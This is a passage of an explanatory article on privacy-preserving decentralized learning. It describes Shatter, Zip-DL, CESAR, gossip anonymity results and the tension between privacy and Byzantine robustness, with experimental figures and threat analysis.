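The benefit shrank as nodes had more neighbours, and it was mostly marginal for mislabelled examples, which the researchers planted because models memorize them easily. Uneven data made the attack more successful in every round, and changing partners did not fully make up for this. Models that overfitted early in training stayed vulnerable even after they had begun to generalize better. Random partners therefore give partial protection, and Shatter adds to it by changing what each message contains.

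### How Shatter works

In each round of Shatter, a node

1. trains its model on its own data;
2. splits the parameters at random into k chunks that do not overlap, and gives each chunk to one of its k virtual nodes, which are small programs on remote machines that act on its behalf;
3. has each virtual node send its chunk to r others, in a random topology of virtual nodes that changes every round;
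4. collects the chunks its virtual nodes have received and averages them into its model as in Epidemic Learning, but separately for each parameter.

With k = 16, each message carries one sixteenth of the model. A node still shares all its parameters every round, unlike in methods that save bandwidth by sending only some of them.

Shatter assigns parameters to chunks at random, because splitting them in order would put the whole final layer, which is especially revealing, into one chunk. The chunks do not overlap, because a value that appeared in two of them would let a recipient recognise that both came from the same node. All nodes use the same split throughout training. If the split changed, an attacker could follow one virtual node late in training, when parameters barely change, and gradually collect the entire model.

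### What the experiments found

Biswas and colleagues tested Shatter on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 photographs, the sentiment of tweets, and film ratings. They compared it with unprotected Epidemic Learning and with Muffliato, which adds noise to models. With k = 8, Shatter's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 3.21 points higher than Epidemic Learning's, and it performed no worse on the other two tasks. Shatter also made membership inference less successful on all three. The largest reduction in the attack's AUC in any round was 25.8% for photographs but only 4.0% for tweets, where the attack barely beat guessing even without Shatter.

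They then varied k on CIFAR-10, with 100 nodes and r = 6. The communication figures below follow from the paper's formulas, which give 2 + 1/r times the data and 2k + k/r times the messages of ordinary decentralized learning.

| | Epidemic Learning | Shatter, k = 2 | Shatter, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average test accuracy | 51.7% | 53.2% | 55.3% |
| Membership inference, median AUC | 88% | 83% | 58% |
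| Data sent, relative | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Messages sent, relative | 1 | 4.3 | 34.7 |

The linkability attack identified the right node 36.5% of the time against Epidemic Learning and 2.5% against Shatter with k = 16. Guessing would be right 1% of the time. In a separate test on ImageNet photographs, reconstructions were hard to interpret at k = 4 and above and had no recognisable content at k = 16.

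The gain in accuracy is unusual for a privacy measure. Biswas and colleagues attribute it to better mixing, because each node receives small parts of many models instead of a few whole ones. The gain depends on nodes sending all their parameters. When they sent only a random eighth, accuracy fell 16.9 points below Epidemic Learning's. Shatter also more than doubles the data transferred, because every chunk passes through virtual nodes on its way out and back. This fits poorly with Kermarrec's wish for frugal systems, although faster training offsets some of the extra traffic.

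Membership inference and linkability attacks need a complete model, so the attacker filled in the missing fifteen sixteenths with the average model from the previous round. These adaptations of known attacks mostly failed, but that doesn't show that a chunk is safe, because an attack designed for chunks might do better.

### What the theorems cover

Biswas and colleagues proved that Shatter converges, with a main error term that shrinks as nodes are added, as in D-PSGD. They also proved that as k grows, a node is less likely to receive another node's whole model in a round and receives a smaller part of it on average.

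These two privacy results differ greatly in strength. With 100 nodes and r = 8, the paper's formulas give a node an 8.1% chance of receiving another particular node's entire model in Epidemic Learning, and practically no chance in Shatter with k = 16. But the average share of that model it receives falls only from 8.1% to 7.7%. Nodes in Shatter therefore receive almost as much of each other's models, but in frequent fragments instead of an occasional whole model.

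The last theorem gives an upper bound on the mutual information between the parameters an attacker received and those it did not, a measure of how much the fragments reveal about the rest of the model. It assumes that the parameters follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). The bound falls as the attacker receives fewer parameters, but under the theorem's assumptions it is always at least d^(d/2), where d is the number of parameters received. For a sixteenth of the CIFAR-10 model, or about 718,000 parameters, that is a number with over two million digits.

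The theorem also doesn't address what the received parameters reveal about the training data, which is what a patient would care about. It doesn't guarantee differential privacy, which would limit how much one person's data can change what an observer sees. The case for Shatter therefore depends on its experiments.

### Who could put the pieces back together

Shatter is meant for a network with known members, such as a group of hospitals, in which everyone follows the protocol and nobody colludes. It also assumes that no outsider can tell which virtual nodes belong to whom. In the version Biswas and colleagues tested, a central coordinator draws the topology without knowing who owns the virtual nodes. They suggest peer sampling could replace the coordinator.

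Shatter's privacy comes mostly from hiding which node each chunk came from. With 100 nodes, k = 16 and r = 8, a node's virtual nodes receive 128 chunks per round, or about 1.3 for each other node. A single curious node therefore often holds two or more chunks of the same model, but it can't tell which chunks belong together.

Suppose two hospitals collude against a third, and each has received a different sixteenth of its model. If they know where the chunks came from, they can combine them into a random eighth of the model, the same share that produced only blurred photographs in the first demonstration. Four hospitals with a chunk each would hold a quarter, as if k were 4. Biswas and colleagues likewise reason that collusion has the same effect as larger chunks, and that if all the other nodes collude, the victim is no better off than in Epidemic Learning.

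An attacker can also collect more of a model over time. Each chunk has a 7.7% chance of reaching a given node in any round, so one curious node would need about 40 rounds on average to see all sixteen chunks of a victim's model, and two colluding nodes would need about half that. The CIFAR-10 runs lasted 300 rounds. Late in training, parameters change little, so a model assembled from different rounds' chunks would be nearly current. Two colluding hospitals are thus a modest threat while the chunks' ownership stays hidden, but if it leaks, even one hospital can eventually undo most of the protection.

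Ordinary details of a deployment could reveal who owns which virtual nodes. If a hospital runs all its virtual nodes on its own network, their addresses may identify it. A cloud company that hosts virtual nodes for several hospitals could see which hospital pays for each one. In the paper's simulations of unreliable connections, a node's virtual nodes all go offline when it does, so anyone who sees the same sixteen repeatedly disappear together could guess that they share an owner. A deployment would need to hide these patterns, and the experiments did not test whether it could.

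Shatter protects only the models that nodes exchange during training. The finished model can still leak information about its training data. To limit this, Biswas and colleagues suggest adding noise to the parameters before splitting them, which somewhat reduces accuracy.

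## Noise, masking and the anonymity of gossip

Shatter makes known attacks less successful, but it sets no mathematical limit on what an observer can infer about a person. Differential privacy does set one, usually by adding random noise. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible outputs,

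Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε is small, whatever an observer sees would have been almost as likely without that person's data. The δ is a small allowance for rare failures. Suppose δ is zero and an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was used. After the attack, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure with ε = 0.1, 73% with ε = 1, and 99.995% with ε = 10. A large ε therefore guarantees almost nothing, although real attacks may be much less accurate than the limit allows.

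Some privacy guarantees cover a single record, and others cover everything a node holds, which is harder. Repeated messages also weaken the guarantee. *Privacy Preserving Gossip Learning* (Bayram, Belabbas and Başar, 2026) uses simple accounting that adds up the ε of each update, so 300 updates at 0.1 come to 30. Tighter accounting gives a lower total, but the total still grows with every round.

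### What independent noise does to training

A trusted server can average everyone's updates and add noise once. A change in one of n updates shifts the average by only 1/n as much, so a little noise is enough to hide it. Without a trusted server, each node must add enough noise to hide its own update before sending it. Much of this noise cancels in the average, but the variance that remains is n times larger than with a trusted server. In decentralized learning, less noise cancels in each round because a node averages with only a few neighbours.

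Muffliato, a method from 2022, deals with this by averaging many times between gradient steps. Its designers recommend ten rounds, which means ten times the communication. In the Shatter paper, Biswas and colleagues tested it on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 photographs at three noise levels. At 0.025, the model trained well, but membership inference was only marginally less successful than against Epidemic Learning. At 0.05, training broke down after about 45 rounds, when the loss stopped being a valid number. At 0.1, the model never converged, so the attack's low success has no practical value.

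This test calls for some caution because the designers of a rival method ran it. Two of them, Mathieu Even and Laurent Massoulié, also helped design Muffliato, however, so the set-up seems unlikely to have been deliberately unfair. A more serious limitation is that the test covered only three noise levels on one task, so a level between 0.025 and 0.05 might still work.

### Zip-DL: noise that cancels

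Biswas, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning*, introduced Zip-DL, which Kermarrec's group developed with researchers in Rennes. A Zip-DL node sends each neighbour a differently disturbed copy of its model and keeps a disturbed copy for itself. When all copies have equal weight, the node

1. draws a random number for each copy of a parameter;
2. subtracts the average of these numbers from each of them, so that they sum to zero;
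3. adds one of the results to each copy.

Suppose the parameter is 10 and the node has two neighbours. The node draws 4, −1 and 3, then subtracts their average, 2, to get noise of +2, −3 and +1. It keeps 12 and sends 7 to one neighbour and 11 to the other. Neither neighbour receives the true value, but the three copies still average 10, so the noise leaves the average of all models in the network unchanged. If the two neighbours collude and average their copies, they get 9 instead of 10 because the node kept the copy with the +2 noise.

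Nodes don't need to coordinate their noise, and they average their models only once per gradient step. The noise still disturbs each node's model right after an exchange, and the errors cancel only as the models mix over later rounds.

Zip-DL protects against honest-but-curious nodes that see only the messages they receive, not against someone who can watch the whole network. Its privacy guarantee sets a separate limit for each pair of nodes on how much one node's data can change what the other sees. The formula extends to colluding nodes by combining everything they receive.

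The proofs offer limited assurance for training neural networks. Biswas and colleagues show that, for strongly convex losses, the noise affects only a term of the error that shrinks with the square of the number of rounds, so it matters less as training continues. Neural networks do not have strongly convex losses. The privacy theorem for training also assumes that Gaussian noise in a model produces Gaussian noise in its gradient, which is generally untrue of neural networks. One factor in the theorem's bound more than doubles every round and exceeds 10³⁰ after 100 rounds. The accumulated noise cannot offset this growth, so the theorem gives no useful limit for a long training run. A separate bound for averaging without training is tighter and does not need the assumption about gradients.

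The experiments, which used 128 nodes with six neighbours each, are more encouraging. Most nodes held only two of CIFAR-10's ten categories. With noise about a quarter the size of a typical gradient, Zip-DL cut the success of the linkability attack, which tries to match a model to its owner's data, by 52 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 4 points. Muffliato needed 10.5 times more communication than Zip-DL to reach 50% accuracy with similar protection. With half as much noise and neighbours that changed every round, Zip-DL matched the accuracy of unprotected training.

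These attacks examined one message at a time. In a fixed topology, a curious neighbour receives a new noisy copy of the same node's model every round, and late in training the model barely changes. If the noise is independent between rounds, averaging 100 copies would make the noise about ten times smaller. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that Zip-DL does particularly well against attacks that do not combine rounds. Changing neighbours should help against this averaging too, since an attacker would collect fewer copies from any one node.

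Other methods make noise cancel between nodes instead of between copies from one node. *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise* (2025) extends this cancellation from pairs of neighbours to the whole network. It accounts for how models mix and reports a better balance between privacy and accuracy. The drawback is that nodes have to coordinate their noise.

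### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides individual values without leaving noise in the result. Suppose node A holds 5, node B holds 8, and they secretly agree on a random mask of 40. A adds the mask and sends 45, B subtracts it and sends −32, and the recipient adds the two messages to get 13. If the mask comes from a large enough range, neither message alone reveals anything about the value it hides.

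This is straightforward in federated learning, where one server receives every message. In a decentralized network, A and B may have different neighbours, and a node that receives only A's message cannot remove the mask. For each recipient, A must therefore agree on a separate set of masks with that recipient's other neighbours.

Masking is also harder when nodes send only some of their parameters, as they often do to save bandwidth, because they may choose different ones. If node A sends parameter 4 with a mask and node B does not send parameter 4, nothing cancels the mask and the sum is useless. If A sends it unmasked, the recipient sees A's true value.

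*Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2024) presents CESAR, a protocol that lets nodes mask their parameters even when each node sends only some of them. Before a node's neighbours send it anything, they tell one another which parameters they have chosen. Each pair of neighbours then masks only the parameters that both have chosen, and a neighbour drops any parameter that has too few masks. In the paper's example, three nodes choose parameters {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. All three can mask parameter 1, and the first two can mask parameter 2. Parameters 3 and 4 were each chosen by only one node, so nobody sends them.

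To make up for the dropped parameters, nodes choose slightly more than they intend to send. With six neighbours each, they choose about 34% of their parameters at random to end up sending 30%.

Biswas and colleagues tested CESAR on five datasets and on models with up to 124 million parameters. Accuracy was close to that of D-PSGD without masks when both sent the same share of parameters. On uneven CIFAR-10 data it was at most 0.46 points lower, because CESAR rounds parameters to fit the masks. CESAR increased communication by 7–11% when nodes chose parameters at random and by 12–35% when they chose the largest ones, because they had to send longer lists of their choices. Nodes still sent 66.7% less data than they would have by sending whole models, but this saving comes from sending fewer parameters, not from the masks.

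The protocol also tolerates node crashes. The best accuracy fell from 72.42% to 72.06% when 10% of nodes crashed in each round after agreeing on masks, and to 71.51% when 20% did.

A node that shares a mask with the victim can collude with the recipient by revealing that mask. To limit this risk, CESAR sets a minimum number of masks, s, that each parameter must carry. The proof shows that up to s colluding nodes cannot work out the exact value of any parameter. Smaller values of s may be enough in practice, since colluding nodes are rarely all neighbours. In simulations of 100 nodes with 25 neighbours each and 15 colluding, the chance that any honest node was exposed was 1.45% at s = 9, and no exposure occurred at s = 13 or above. Raising s from 1 to 3 increased communication by only 9.1% when nodes chose the largest parameters and hardly at all when they chose at random.

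Hiding exact values is a weaker guarantee than differential privacy, because the sum itself can reveal something, especially when it covers few models. Colluding nodes can also subtract their own models from the sum, so that it covers fewer. In a test with five neighbours per node, Biswas and colleagues found that membership inference worked less well on sums than on single models. The attack's AUC score fell by 0.24 when nodes sent whole models and by 0.11 when they sent a random 30%. Even a partial sum of two models gave much better protection than a single model.

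### Hiding who sent a message

Gossip may seem private because a node that receives a rumour can't tell whether the sender started it or passed it on. *Who started this rumor?* (2019) calls this a "folklore belief" and uses differential privacy to measure how private gossip is. *On the Inherent Anonymity of Gossiping* (Guerraoui, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to networks in which not every node can contact every other.

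Differential privacy can be applied to gossip by comparing two possible sources of a message instead of two datasets. A protocol has ε-differential privacy if changing the source changes the probability of anything the curious nodes see by a factor of at most e^ε. If f of the n nodes are curious and each of the n − f honest nodes is equally likely to be the source, the curious nodes can identify it with a probability of at most e^ε/(n − f).

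Guerraoui and colleagues proved that no gossip protocol can achieve an ε below ln(f − 1), where f is the number of curious nodes, because those nodes can guess that the first honest node to contact one of them is the source. With 1,000 nodes, ten of them curious, the upper limit on their chance of identifying the source cannot be lower than 9/990, or 0.9%, compared with 0.1% for a blind guess.

Poorly connected networks protect anonymity much less well. If a single curious node links two groups of hospitals, it sees every message that crosses and knows which group it came from, so it can rule out every hospital in the other group as the source. More generally, no finite ε is possible if an adversary controls enough well-placed nodes to cut the network in two. Passing messages randomly within each group doesn't help, because every message between the groups must still go through the curious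 nodes.

Gossip protocols can guarantee anonymity in well-connected networks, but this slows the message down. If only one node holds the message at a time and passes it to a random neighbour, ε is close to the best possible, but reaching every node takes on the order of n log n steps. If every holder passes it to two neighbours, the time falls to about log n, but the guarantee becomes meaningless. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constants, the first protocol takes about 7,000 steps and the second about seven. The constants in the general guarantee are also large. In the same network with ten curious nodes, the proven upper bound on the chance of identifying the source is at least 24%, even for the slow protocol.

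These results do not apply directly to model training. Guerraoui and colleagues assume that a message's contents do not help to identify its source, but the linkability attack uses those contents to identify people. Epidemic Learning nodes also send their own models directly, so the recipient normally knows the sender. Guerraoui and colleagues leave the use of their techniques in decentralized learning as an open problem.

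Hiding the sender is also different from hiding the data. An anonymous message that identifies someone as a cancer patient still harms that person. With secure aggregation, the recipient knows which nodes contributed but not what each one sent.

### Private updates are harder to check

Defences against Byzantine nodes, which may send false models, rely on inspecting and comparing models. Privacy methods make this harder. If B in the earlier example sends a false value, the recipient sees only a wrong sum and can't tell who caused it. Noise also hides false values. If honest values lie between 1.0 and 1.2, a false value of 3 stands out, but not once every node adds noise of that size. Anonymity makes it difficult to exclude a node that repeatedly sends false values. Shatter, Zip-DL and CESAR all assume that nodes follow the protocol, so none of them resolves the conflict between privacy and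 defence against Byzantine nodes.

Part of the conflict is unavoidable. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) established that when nodes add noise locally and some are Byzantine, stronger privacy and robustness reduce accuracy. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) showed that more noise does not always widen the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data, even though it makes honest and false updates harder to tell apart.

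In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) reduced the loss of accuracy by letting each pair of nodes share a secret. Their method, CafCor, uses a server that the nodes do not have to trust with their data. One node in each pair adds noise and the other subtracts the same noise, and each node also adds some noise of its own. The server then finds the direction in which the updates vary most and gives less weight to the updates furthest from the average in that direction. It repeats this until it has removed enough weight to limit the influence of false updates.

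Leaving out constants and the effect of uneven data, with d parameters and f malicious nodes the errors are

- d/(n²ε²) with a trusted server;
- (f + 1)d/(n²ε²) with CafCor;
- d/(nε²) with independent local noise.

With 100 nodes, five of them malicious, the error is six times as large with CafCor as with a trusted server, and 100 times as large with local noise. In experiments with the same number of nodes and evenly spread data, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits, the same as training with a trusted server and no malicious nodes. Its accuracy fell by 8 points when the malicious nodes shared their secrets with the server. With local noise, accuracy was around 30% or below.

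The formal privacy guarantee in these tests was weak. ε ranged from 26.4 to 39.6, and even the lowest value would let the attacker in the 50% example become practically certain. The guarantee covers a node's entire dataset, which is a demanding target, but the experiments mainly show that CafCor uses a given privacy budget more efficiently.

*Giskard* finds medians by counting values below a threshold. Small committees compute the counts on encrypted shares, check that each node has contributed only a zero or a one, and add noise to the total. A false contribution can therefore change a count by at most one.

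The drawback is that each step of the search needs a separate noisy count for every parameter in every round. For a model of Zip-DL's size (89,834 parameters), 100 rounds and 20 search steps, the paper's formula gives noise of about 9,500 on each count at an ε of roughly 8. With a million nodes that is about 1% of the total, but with 100 hospitals the noise would be far larger than the count itself.
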